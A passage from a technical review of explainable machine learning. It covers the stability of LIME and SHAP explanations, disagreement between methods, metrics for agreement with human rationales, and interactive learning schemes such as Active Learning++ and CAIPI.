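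LIME also applies its own encoding by default. The standard software sorts each numerical feature into four bands before fitting the linear model, and Patel had to switch this off to test anything. With the bands switched back on, the linear model matched the forest better, and its median R² rose from 0.55 to 0.62, where 1 means it reproduces the forest's outputs exactly and 0 means it does no better than a constant. But the coefficients then described age bands rather than ages.

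Categorical features cause a related problem. The forest represents occupation as 15 yes-or-no columns, so an explanation would give occupation 15 separate attributions. Someone who considers occupation irrelevant would have to strike out all 15. LIME would also vary the columns independently, creating people with two occupations or none.

These results come from one forest and one altered feature, so they show that the effect can be large but are little evidence of how large it usually is.

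### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should have similar explanations, and found that common methods scored badly on this. They proposed to measure the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input,

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the list of attributions for x, and x′ ranges over inputs near x. The double bars measure the length of a difference, so a small L means a stable explanation.

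Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Beyond single-model XAI*, 2025) report some of the worst stability scores for LIME and SHAP. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets and compared the two methods with DeepLIFT, which works only on neural networks because it passes the output back through the network's layers. For each test input, they made slightly altered copies, mostly by moving its numerical features about 5% of the way towards a typical example nearby, and kept the copies with the same predicted class. The stability score is the average Spearman correlation between the attributions for the original input and those for its copies.

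| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Heloc | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

SHAP's poor numbers here need careful interpretation. Unlike DeepLIFT, LIME and sampled versions of SHAP use random sampling, so they would score below 1 even if the copies were identical to the original. Rank correlation also treats every feature alike. In an explanation with 12 features, one may dominate while the other 11 are close to zero. If the dominant feature always stays on top and the others change places at random, the Spearman correlation averages only about 0.23, even though a person who reads only the top of the list would notice no change.

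Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, avoid both problems. They used tree models, for which SHAP can compute exact values, so sampling noise drops out. Their stability index also gives more weight to the features at the top of the list. They add random noise of about 3% to the numerical features of an input, explain 20 noisy copies, and compute

CIES = 1 − (average weighted change in the attributions) / (weighted size of the original attributions)

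with a floor of 0. Each feature's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With two features, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the original attributions are 0.4 and 0.2, their weighted size is 0.33. A change of 0.1 in the top feature lowers the index to 0.8, while the same change in the other feature lowers it only to 0.9.

They applied the index to 100 test cases in each of three datasets, which covered customers who leave, credit risk and employees who quit. On the original data, SHAP scored between 0.81 and 0.97. Across all their tests, including some with rebalanced training data, random forests averaged 0.93. CatBoost, a method that builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, averaged nearly the same. Two similar methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, averaged 0.86 and 0.85. LIME scored between 0.52 and 0.83 on the same models and original data, probably in part because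 its sampling noise lowers its score.

So SHAP looks far less stable than LIME in one study and more stable in the other. The studies used different kinds of model, ways of computing SHAP values and measures of stability, so neither result can be attributed to SHAP alone. The choice of measure can change the result considerably. When Văduva and colleagues converted L(x) to a score from 0 to 1, random forests scored 0.84 and CatBoost only 0.31, although the two scored almost the same on CIES. L(x) uses only the worst change and counts all features equally, so one unimportant but volatile feature can lower the score sharply.

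A faithful explanation may change sharply after a small change in the input. If a decision tree sends patients under 50 down one branch and the rest down another, the reasons for its predictions may differ between a patient of 49 and one of 50, and a smooth explanation would hide that jump. Văduva and colleagues checked how far their index reflects changes in the predictions. For random forests, about half of the variation in the index was associated with prediction stability, but for the boosted models it was only 11% to 20%. Many explanations therefore changed while the predicted probability hardly did.

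### Retraining the model

In interactive learning, the model changes after every round, so the explanation of the same input can change too. Some of these changes are intended. If a person strikes out "13" from an explanation and it no longer appears after retraining, the correction may have worked.

Retraining can also change explanations even when accuracy stays the same. In the colour dataset, the corner rule and the top-row rule are equally accurate, but correct explanations of them would list entirely different pixels. If a retrained model switched from one rule to the other, the switch would not be detectable from its accuracy. More samples would make each explanation more precise but would not remove the difference between them, because the models themselves differ.

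Changes to the training data can also affect stability. Văduva and colleagues retrained their models after adding synthetic examples of the rarer class, a common remedy when one class is much smaller than the other. On the employee dataset, where only 16% had quit, LightGBM's accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 87.4%, but the stability of its SHAP explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and to 0 for some employees. This matters for explanatory interactive learning, which often turns corrections into synthetic training examples. Those examples are of a different kind, so the effect may not carry over, but this should be tested.

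Patel suggests a simple control for claims of this sort: measure how much the explanation changes when only the seed changes. Suppose "13" had a coefficient of 0.10 before a correction and has 0.07 after it. If two runs on the old model typically differ by 0.04, the drop of 0.03 is not evidence that the correction had any effect.

Explanations are likely to be worst in the first rounds. Teso and Kersting point out that a model trained on very little data can have arbitrarily bad explanations. These may produce informative corrections, but they may also draw the person's attention to irrelevant parts of the input. Teso and Kersting recommend showing explanations only after several rounds of ordinary labelling.

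### Disagreement between methods

In the "not bad" example, occlusion gives the word "bad" a score of 0.4, SHAP gives it 0, and LIME gives it 0 or 0.24 depending on the kernel width. None of these scores contains sampling error. Krishna and colleagues called such conflicts between methods the disagreement problem. According to Patel, they found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that practitioners resolve these disagreements with rules of thumb.

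Taking more samples makes this kind of disagreement clearer but doesn't reduce it. One response is to average the explanations, as Vascotto and colleagues do with attributions from three models trained on the same data: a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They left out LIME and SHAP because of the scores above. They also acknowledge that averages can hide a conflict. If two models give a feature an attribution of 0.2 and the third gives it −0.4, the average is 0, the same as if all three had given it 0. A further objection in interactive learning is that the person is trying to correct one model, and an average over three doesn't describe it.

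It seems better to choose the explanation method by what the person will judge. If her correction will train the model to keep the same answer when a certain word changes, occlusion comes closer than Shapley values to measuring the effect of that change.

### Remedies for sampling noise

Most proposed remedies address LIME's randomness. S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) adjusts the number of copies as it runs. It selects features one at a time, and at each step it statistically tests whether the leading candidate could be ahead of the runner-up by chance. If so, it draws more copies. This concentrates queries where they are needed, but separating two close features can take many copies, because halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number required.

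BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues introduced in 2021, puts an interval around each coefficient and estimates how many more copies would narrow it to a chosen width. If "13" has a coefficient of 0.05 and an interval from −0.03 to 0.13, an interactive system could leave it off the screen or draw more copies before anyone corrects it. However, the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about how to define the neighbourhood. In the "not bad" example, one kernel width would give "bad" a narrow interval around 0.24, and another would give it a narrow interval around 0.

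DLIME removes the randomness. As Khadka and colleagues describe it, the method groups the training data into clusters and uses real examples near the input instead of random copies, so the same input and model always produce the same explanation. But DLIME needs access to the training data, and if the chosen examples represent the model's behaviour poorly, it will repeat the same mistake every time.

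### Stable explanations that are wrong

A method that gave every text the same attributions would be perfectly stable but useless, and less extreme versions of this occur in practice. Khadka and colleagues measured both fit and stability when they compared their method, ABLE, with LIME and three LIME variants. They measured fit as the R² on points near the input. To measure stability, they added a little noise to the input, listed the five most important features before and after, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one.

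| Method | Average fit (R²) | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| GLIME | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| USLIME | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| CALIME | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| ABLE (one of four versions) | 0.91 | 0.92 |

GLIME draws more of its copies close to the input, so it doesn't have to discount distant ones afterwards. This made it slightly more stable than LIME but didn't improve the fit. CALIME tries to draw realistic copies by estimating which features cause which others. It fitted better on average but was by far the least stable. On one network trained to predict credit defaults, LIME had a perfect stability score but an R² of 0.39, so it kept naming the same five features even though its linear model missed most of what the network did near the input.

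ABLE scored well on both stability and fit, which suggests that the trade-off between them can be avoided. Part of its lead may come from the test, because Khadka and colleagues drew the evaluation points for each method from that method's own neighbourhood, so the methods did not all have to match the same part of the network.

Exact calculation doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either, even though it gives the same values on every run. Amoukou and Brunel prove that their example, in which features that play no part in a prediction still get nonzero Shapley values, belongs to a large class. The theorem covers models that divide the inputs into box-shaped regions and use a different linear formula in each, and it assumes independent features and exact Shapley values. A feature can still get a nonzero value just because another region's formula uses it, even if the formula for the input's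 own region leaves it out and the feature doesn't affect which region an input falls into.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves a limit on SHAP and every other method with two properties: the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. If the model could be any member of a reasonably rich class, such as neural networks, these attributions can be no better than random guessing for answering certain questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

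Suppose a risk score depends only on age and is 0.4 higher at 70 than at the background age of 50. SHAP attributions must add up to this difference, so age gets 0.4 whether the risk rises steadily from 50 onwards or peaks at 65 and is falling by 70. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether the model would give a 71-year-old a higher or lower risk than a 70-year-old, but querying the model with the age set to 71 would show this.

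The theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a general guarantee for SHAP, however many samples a team uses, but it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most trained models. It also doesn't cover LIME, whose coefficients need not sum to any particular value. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about that directly.

People can also manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations deliberately, so that a biased model looks harmless.

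### Corrections based on a single run

Teso and Kersting let a person strike out only the features that an explanation lists. Since they allow LIME only a few nonzero coefficients, a feature near the cut-off appears in some runs' lists but not others. If the word "13" appears in 30% of runs, a person who sees a single run has a 30% chance of seeing it, and she will probably strike it out if she does. If a post contains ten such words, each run will list three of them on average, and different runs will often list different words.

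The ten runs of LIME that Teso and Kersting used for each prediction reduce this problem. A rule that keeps a feature only if it appears in at least six of ten independent runs would let "13" through with probability

Σ C(10, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.047, for k from 6 to 10

or about 5% of the time. A word that LIME lists in 70% of runs would pass about 85% of the time. For a word listed in half of all runs the chance is 38%, so the rule mostly helps with words that are clearly on one side of the cut-off.

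Ten runs take ten times as many queries as one, so at 5,000 copies per run, each explanation takes 50,000. For the image network that needed about ten minutes per explanation, the person would wait more than an hour and a half. Using the same 50,000 copies in one long run would cut the sampling error in each coefficient to about a third. But separate runs also show how often each feature appears on the list, which a system can display directly.

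Filtering can also hide features that the model does use. "13" may be near the cut-off because the model relies on it only weakly, or because importance is split among several headers and numbers. If "13" is a real shortcut, the six-in-ten rule will hide it 95% of the time. Showing every word that appears in at least one of the ten runs would reveal it 97% of the time, but would also add a lot of noise. Deleting a doubtful word and querying the model once more may take less computation, although this check fails when the model can use another word instead.

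Repeated runs also share their settings, so a person who sees them agree can't tell whether different settings would change the explanation. With the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and enough copies in each run, the coefficient for "bad" would be near 0.24 in all ten runs. With equal weights, it would be near 0 in all ten.

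## Measuring agreement with a human justification and using it to choose questions

A researcher has to put an explanation and a person's reasons in the same form before scoring how closely they match. LIME and SHAP give each feature a signed number, but people seldom justify a label that way. They highlight words, outline part of an image, rank features or, less often, divide points among features.

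### Converting explanations and rationales

Most language datasets record human justifications as highlighted text, which becomes a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each token (a word or part of a word) that the person marked. The attributions then have to become ones and zeros too, which requires a cut-off. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes the most common choice, which is to keep the tokens with the top k% of scores. In some datasets the annotators marked whole sentences, so every "the" and "of" in those sentences gets a one, although a good explanation would probably leave such words out.

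For images, the rationale is usually a box or an outline around the object. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) compared such regions with the five image patches that LIME ranked as most important to the prediction. Using a fixed number of patches limits the possible agreement, because if the object covers only two patches, at least three of the five must lie outside it, however good the model is. For some text models, the paper instead added words in order of importance until the model was 85% confident from those words alone.

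To compare an explanation with a human ranking, the researcher only has to sort the words by their values, but must decide how to treat negative values. In a ranking by signed value, a word that counts strongly against the predicted class ends up at the bottom, below words that make no difference. Sorting by absolute value avoids this but discards the direction of the effect. If the human rationale is numeric, such as the dollar amounts that Lundberg and Lee's participants assigned to three men, the researcher has to rescale so that the human's and the model's numbers have the same total.

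For some labels, a person has nothing to mark. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) studied six text datasets, including one of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. The highlights cover about 35% of an attacking comment on average and under 5% of a harmless one. A comment is labelled "no attack" because it contains no attack, and highlighting can't express that. Any explanation that lists a word will have zero overlap with an empty rationale.

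### How the scores work

Suppose an explanation E lists {not, bad, film}, while the person's rationale H is {not, bad}. The usual scores for two sets are

- precision = |E ∩ H| / |E| = 2/3, the share of the explanation that the person also marked
- recall = |E ∩ H| / |H| = 2/2 = 1, the share of the person's words that the explanation lists
- token F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8
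- intersection over union (IoU) = |E ∩ H| / |E ∪ H| = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

E ∩ H contains the words on both lists, and E ∪ H contains the words on at least one. For a single text, F1 and IoU determine each other, since F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), but F1 is higher unless both are 0 or both are 1.

"IoU F1" can also refer to a score based on spans, which are unbroken runs of tokens. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of text datasets with human rationales, counts a span from the explanation as a match if its IoU with a human span exceeds 0.5, then calculates F1 from the matches. If "not", "bad" and "film" are next to each other in the text, the explanation and the person each have one span, and these match because their IoU is 0.67. The same explanation therefore scores 0.67 on IoU, 0.8 on token-level F1 and 1 on span-level IoU F1.

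All of these scores depend on the cut-off. Suppose the text is "not a bad film" and the attributions are 0.5 for "not", 0.3 for "film", 0.2 for "bad" and 0 for "a". Keeping three words gives the F1 of 0.8 above, but keeping two gives {not, film} and an F1 of 0.5. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports both the average F1 over 19 cut-offs and the F1 from keeping as many tokens as the person marked.

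The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require choosing a single cut-off. It is computed by going down the explanation's ranking and recording the precision each time recall rises. In the example, the person marked the top word, "not", so precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. The second word, "film", is unmarked, so recall does not change. The third, "bad", is marked, so recall rises to 1, with a precision of 2/3. Each marked word contributes half of the recall, so the area is ½ · 1 + ½ · 2/3 ≈ 0.83.

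An AUPRC means little without the share of words that people marked, because a random ranking of a long text scores roughly that share. In Carton and colleagues' datasets, highlights cover about 11% of the words in full film reviews and 35% in short review snippets, so a score of 0.35 would be well above chance on the full reviews and close to chance on the snippets. F1 also depends on this share. An explanation that lists every word would have an F1 of about 0.20 on a review with 11% of its words marked, and about 0.51 on a snippet with 35%.

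For rankings, Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of features:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

where n is the number of features, C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a person judging someone's income ranks the features as education, occupation, age and hours worked, and the model's explanation has age ahead of occupation. Four features make six pairs, of which five agree and one doesn't, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

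Swapping the top two features would also have given 0.67, although a disagreement about the main reason seems more serious than one about the third. Ties are also a problem. If LIME gives only three of 12 features a nonzero coefficient, the other nine are tied, so 36 of the 66 pairs have no order to compare.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

All these scores measure plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, because an explanation can have either without the other. For example, a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote would sound human whatever the classifier was doing. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social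 Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

That objection is strong against using plausibility to choose between explanation methods, because the method that scores highest could be the one that best hides the model's faults. The objection is weaker when plausibility is used to test the model. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) use it this way in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for models that work on graphs. They treat plausibility as part of evaluating the model and evaluate the explanation methods separately. They also object to calling agreement with people "accuracy", since an explanation can match human reasoning without showing the model's. Explanatory interactive learning needs plausibility as a test of the model, and that test works only if the explanation is faithful.

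Researchers usually test faithfulness by deleting words and querying the model. Let p(x) be the model's probability for its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the set of words in a rationale. In the form that Carton and colleagues use,

- sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r alone))
- comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without r))

Sufficiency is high if the listed words are enough for the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if the model can't make the prediction without them. (Chan and colleagues define sufficiency as the drop in score when only the listed words are kept, so lower is better in their results.) The sentiment model from earlier gives "not bad" a score of 0.8, "not" 0.4 and "bad" 0.1. As a one-word explanation, "not" has a sufficiency of 1 − (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. For "bad", the values are 0.3 and 0.4. A single word's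 comprehensiveness equals its occlusion value unless that value is negative.

Neither number is enough to determine whether an explanation is faithful. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, and the available proxies rest on different assumptions, so their results can differ between tasks and models.

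### Reading a low score, and a high one

Interactive learning aims to find low agreement scores that are caused by a fault in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". If a person had marked the religious words in the same post, those words would not have overlapped with the explanation, because the model had relied on the wrong ones.

The explanation method can also lower the score. Suppose a person gives "not" and "bad" 0.5 credit each for making "not bad" positive. Scaled to a total of 1, the SHAP values of 0.3 and 0 become 1 and 0, while the occlusion values of 0.7 and 0.4 become about 0.64 and 0.36. Occlusion agrees with her much better, although both methods explain the same model. The score can also change between LIME runs because the explanation changes.

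Sometimes the annotator is responsible for the disagreement. One comment in Carton and colleagues' data contains two insults, but the annotator marked only one. An explanation that listed the other would look wrong even though it had found real evidence. People also differ in how much they mark. The two students in Zaidan and colleagues' study had overlaps of 70% and 42%. Treated as precision and recall, these give an F1 of about 0.53, even though any overlap counted as a match. It would be odd to expect a much higher score from a model on the same reviews.

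A single score cannot distinguish between these causes, but simple checks can help. These include deleting a disputed word and querying the model again, recomputing the explanation with another seed or method, and asking a second annotator.

High agreement scores can also mislead. A doctor and a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would both list asthma as a reason, but asthma raises the doctor's estimate of risk and lowers the model's. Scores that compare sets of features, or rankings by absolute value, ignore the direction of each feature's effect.

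A shortcut can also lie inside the region a person marked. Boggust and colleagues examined a model that predicted reviewers' ratings of a beer's appearance. In most reviews, nearly all the words it relied on fell within the sentences about appearance, so precision was high. But some correct predictions rested on the single word "beautiful", which could also describe the taste. The model had learned to detect general praise, and because the human rationale was a whole sentence, this counted as agreement in the overlap score. Agreement will also look better than it should if the explainer misses a feature the model uses, as LIME missed the flower measurements in Ross and colleagues' test.

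### Human rationales that are not enough for the model

Measuring agreement treats the human rationale as the right answer. Carton and colleagues tested this by applying sufficiency and comprehensiveness to what people had marked. Besides the Wikipedia comments and the two sets of film reviews, their datasets covered reading comprehension, fact checking, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained four kinds of model on each, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT. Some individual cases show how the scores can go wrong:

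| Text | What the annotator marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about an album's release year, with an encyclopedia passage | Evidence without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| A comment with two insults | One insult | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| "A man sits on a couch", against a claim that he is lying down | The two conflicting verbs | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| A polite comment | Nothing | 0.971 | 0 |

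In the first two cases the annotator left something out. In the third the rationale is good, but the model had not learned that sitting and lying down conflict, so the two verbs alone did not reproduce its prediction. The polite comment has a high sufficiency only because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. To correct for this, Carton and colleagues subtract the sufficiency of an empty rationale and rescale:

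normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of the empty rationale) / (1 − sufficiency of the empty rationale)

An empty rationale then scores 0. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text.

RoBERTa was generally the most accurate model, but in five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only about 0.3 to 0.5, so removing every word that people considered important often left much of the model's confidence intact. Perhaps a more accurate model uses more of the context that people skip. It may also be more sensitive to the unnatural fragments that remain after deletion. The scores kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

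A rationale with low sufficiency can still be useful for prediction. Carton and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on the highlighted parts alone, using one version trained on full texts and one trained on highlights. In four of the six datasets, at least one version was more accurate than the model given the full texts. In reading comprehension, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, so confidence fell when the model was given only the highlights, but accuracy rose.

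Some of these gains may come from label leakage. In the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, annotators highlighted close to 40% of the text when it did follow and about 16% when the two sentences were unrelated. A model trained on the highlights could partly infer the label from how much text it receives. The annotators already knew the label when they highlighted, so this clue wouldn't be available for a new text.

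Carton and colleagues also deleted random parts of each rationale to see how fast the scores fell. In the film reviews and Wikipedia comments, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell fast, which suggests that the rationales contain several pieces of evidence that are each enough on their own. Two people, or a person and a model, could then pick different words and both be right. The annotators of the full film reviews were not asked to mark all the evidence, and they marked about 82 words out of 774. Precision on those reviews is therefore hard to interpret, because a word outside the highlights may be evidence that the annotator didn't mark.

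### Differences between explainers and between groups

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured agreement on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts. Annotators had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, highlighted their reasons and noted which group it targeted. The researchers explained three text models with SHAP and with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a background input to the real one, so it needs access to the model's internals. The gap in the table is the difference in average AUPRC between the targeted groups with the best and worst agreement.

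| Model | AUPRC, integrated gradients | AUPRC, SHAP | Gap, integrated gradients | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa with additional training | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Both explainers rank the models in the same order, but the choice of explainer affects the score about as much as the choice of model. BERT explained with integrated gradients scores 0.52, the same as the best model explained with SHAP. Comparing one model's SHAP score with another's integrated gradients score could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which model's reasons are closer to human reasons.

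The groups are the people that the posts target, such as women, refugees or Jewish people, not the groups that the annotators belong to, so the study doesn't show whether a model agrees better with some annotators than with others. With integrated gradients, BERT's agreement was best on posts about women, at 0.58, and worst on posts about refugees, at 0.47. (These scores are 0.11 apart, although the paper gives BERT's gap as 0.08.) Talukdar and colleagues caution that estimates for the smaller groups, including refugees, are less reliable. A gap could also come from the annotations, because if annotators mark a larger share of the words in posts about one group, even a random ranking would have a higher AUPRC there.

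One kind of training mainly raised average agreement, and another mainly narrowed the gap between groups. Training RoBERTa to predict the annotators' highlights raised its AUPRC with integrated gradients from 0.55 to 0.58 but narrowed the gap only from 0.058 to 0.052. Training it to discard information about the targeted group narrowed the gap to 0.036 but raised agreement only to 0.56. The best model in the table was trained both ways. A team that checks only the average could therefore miss that its explanations agree with people much better on posts about one group than on posts about another.

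The study's second measure of agreement is harder to interpret. It keeps every word whose attribution is at least the median for that post, which is at least half of the words, and computes the IoU between those words and the human highlights. If people marked a fifth of a post, even a perfect ranking could not score above 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the best model's average of 0.34 may be better than it looks. The study also sets negative attributions to zero. When more than half of a post's words have zero or negative attributions, the median is 0, so the measure keeps every word and the score no longer depends on the explanation.

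### Inspecting agreement case by case

Because one score can have so many causes, some researchers have built tools that help people look at the cases behind it. Shared Interest, the tool by Boggust and colleagues, calculates IoU, precision and recall for every example and sorts the examples into eight patterns:

| Overlap with the human rationale | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
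| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High precision, low recall | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High recall, low precision | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Recognising a tractor from its tyre is an example of "sufficient subset", and recognising a snowmobile from the rider's helmet is an example of "sufficient context". The "confuser" pattern covers the case that Teso and Kersting's scheme leaves out, in which the model relies on the right evidence but still predicts the wrong label. In one example, the model relied on the correct vehicle but classified it as a motor scooter, while its label in the dataset was moped. The label may be at fault, and correcting the explanation would not help.

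In a 30-minute session with Boggust and colleagues, a dermatologist used the tool to inspect a skin cancer classifier through LIME explanations. The classifier had a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over the two classes) of 0.822. The dermatologist tolerated a few predictions based on something other than the lesion, but after seeing how many there were, concluded, "I would discard the model." In some images, the classifier had relied on artefacts that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions.

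The dermatologist did not treat every mismatch as an error. They found it interesting when the model used skin around a lesion as well as the lesion itself, since cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. Automatically penalizing the model for using anything outside the outline would have discouraged it from using that skin. In another case study, a machine-learning researcher used the tool on the beer reviews and found incomplete or incorrect human annotations that they had missed in an earlier analysis of the same data. Each case study had one participant, so the two show that people can find such things with the tool, but not how reliably they do.

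*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that places several explanations of the same random forest side by side. It shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME values as coloured grids. Each cell covers one range of a feature's values and also shows how many of the forest's decision rules use that range. The user judges by eye whether the explanations agree with each other and with what she knows. The tool does not compute an agreement score or collect human rationales.

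In a test on 1,000 German credit applicants, all the methods agreed that having less than 100 marks in savings counted towards a prediction of bad credit risk. They agreed less about age. TreeSHAP and LIME showed one effect for young applicants and the opposite effect for several older groups, while KernelSHAP showed little effect except for the youngest. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so a difference between them probably reflects sampling or the treatment of absent features more than the forest's behaviour. For a feature recording other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed, but the rules showed the opposite effect.

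Kathirgamanathan and colleagues stress that agreement between explanation methods doesn't mean a model is correct or fair. Nor does it mean that the model's reasons match human reasons, since every method could faithfully reflect the same shortcut. Three experts tried the tool on weather data. All three agreed that it would help them avoid overtrusting a model, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction. Using what people find to improve the model remains future work.

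### Choosing questions by agreement

An agreement score can also help decide which example a person should label next. *Active Learning++* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) builds on query by committee, a form of active learning in which the annotator labels the example on which several models disagree most. The models normally count equally, but *Active Learning++* gives more weight to those whose reasons resemble the annotator's.

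They tested it on the Adult Income census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with ten labelled people, five from each income class.
2. Train a committee of ten logistic regressions, each on six examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the labelled ones.
3. Ask the annotator to label a new person and to rank the features by how much they contributed to that label.
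4. Explain each committee model's prediction for the same person, sort the features by importance, and compute Kendall's tau between that ranking and the annotator's.
5. Measure how much the committee disagrees about each unlabelled person, giving models with a higher tau more weight, and ask next about the person with the most disagreement.

A separate logistic regression learns from the labels.

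A simplified example with three models shows how the weights can change which question is chosen. Here, disagreement is the variance of the predicted probabilities, and each model's weight is its tau.

| | Model A (tau 0.8) | Model B (tau 0.6) | Model C (tau 0.1) | Variance, equal weights | Variance, tau weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Person 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

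With equal weights, the system would select person 1 for the next question. But only model C's prediction differs from the others there, and C's reasons don't match the annotator's. The weighted version selects person 2, on whom the two models with reasons closer to hers disagree. This assumes that tau carries over to people the annotator hasn't seen, because she has ranked the features only for people she has already labelled.

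Ghai and colleagues ran 125 queries from each of ten different starting sets. The mean F1 score for predicting income, taken over all the queries, was 0.594 with Active Learning++ and 0.568 with the ordinary committee, a statistically significant difference. Active Learning++ needed an average of 11.8 queries to reach an F1 of 0.54, while the ordinary committee needed 25.9.

Each of those queries takes longer to answer because it asks for a ranking as well as a label. Using fewer queries therefore saves time only if ranking the features takes less than about 1.2 times as long as giving the label, because 11.8 × (1 + 1.2) ≈ 25.9. Deciding whether someone earns more than $50,000 may take a few seconds, and ranking a dozen features could easily take longer.

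The annotator in this experiment was also a program, a logistic regression that Ghai and colleagues trained on the whole training set. They used its predictions as the labels and its feature rankings as the rationales. The committee and the learner were logistic regressions too, and in such models a feature's importance is its value multiplied by its coefficient. The rankings therefore reveal a good deal about the coefficients the learner must estimate, and a high tau roughly means that a committee model already resembles the annotator. A person's ranking would contain mistakes and omissions, and it might reflect reasoning that no logistic regression could reproduce. The reported gain is probably closer to the best case than to what a human annotator would achieve.

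Ghai and colleagues also avoided the difficulties of LIME and SHAP by calculating the attributions directly from the coefficients, without sampling noise. They name both methods as options for other kinds of model. With LIME, every question to the annotator would require ten sampled explanations, one for each committee model.

They planned to try other datasets and to run a study with real users. Ghai's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), presents the same experiment as a preliminary result, with both tests still to be done.

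Even with a perfect annotator, the method uses her reasons only to choose the next question, and the learner receives only the label, not her ranking. If every model on the committee relies on the same shortcut, they may all have a low tau, but there is no better model to give more weight to. In the colour dataset, even perfect rankings would not help the learner, because no choice of questions can distinguish the corner rule from the top-row rule.

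## Turning a correction into new training examples

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced CAIPI, which uses LIME to explain the learner's predictions. Unlike *Active Learning++*, CAIPI trains the learner on the person's reasons. It turns each correction into extra labelled examples, which any classifier can learn from.

### CAIPI step by step

CAIPI starts with a set L of labelled examples, a pool U of unlabelled ones and a limit on the number of rounds. It fits a model f to L and then repeats these steps:

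1. Select an informative example x from U, such as the one f is least certain about.
2. Compute the prediction ŷ = f(x).
3. Explain the prediction with LIME, which gives at most k components of the input a nonzero weight.
4. Show the person x, ŷ and the explanation.
5. Record her label y and her correction C, the set of components that LIME lists but she considers irrelevant.
6. For each component in C, make c copies of x with that component altered and the label kept.
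7. Add x and the copies to L, and remove them from U.
8. Refit f to L.

Only steps 3 to 6 go beyond ordinary active learning. If the person strikes out "13" and "Tuesday" in a newsgroup post and c is 3, the system adds six counterexamples, three copies of the post with "13" replaced and three with "Tuesday" replaced. The person corrects an explanation only when the prediction is right, so the copies get a correct label.

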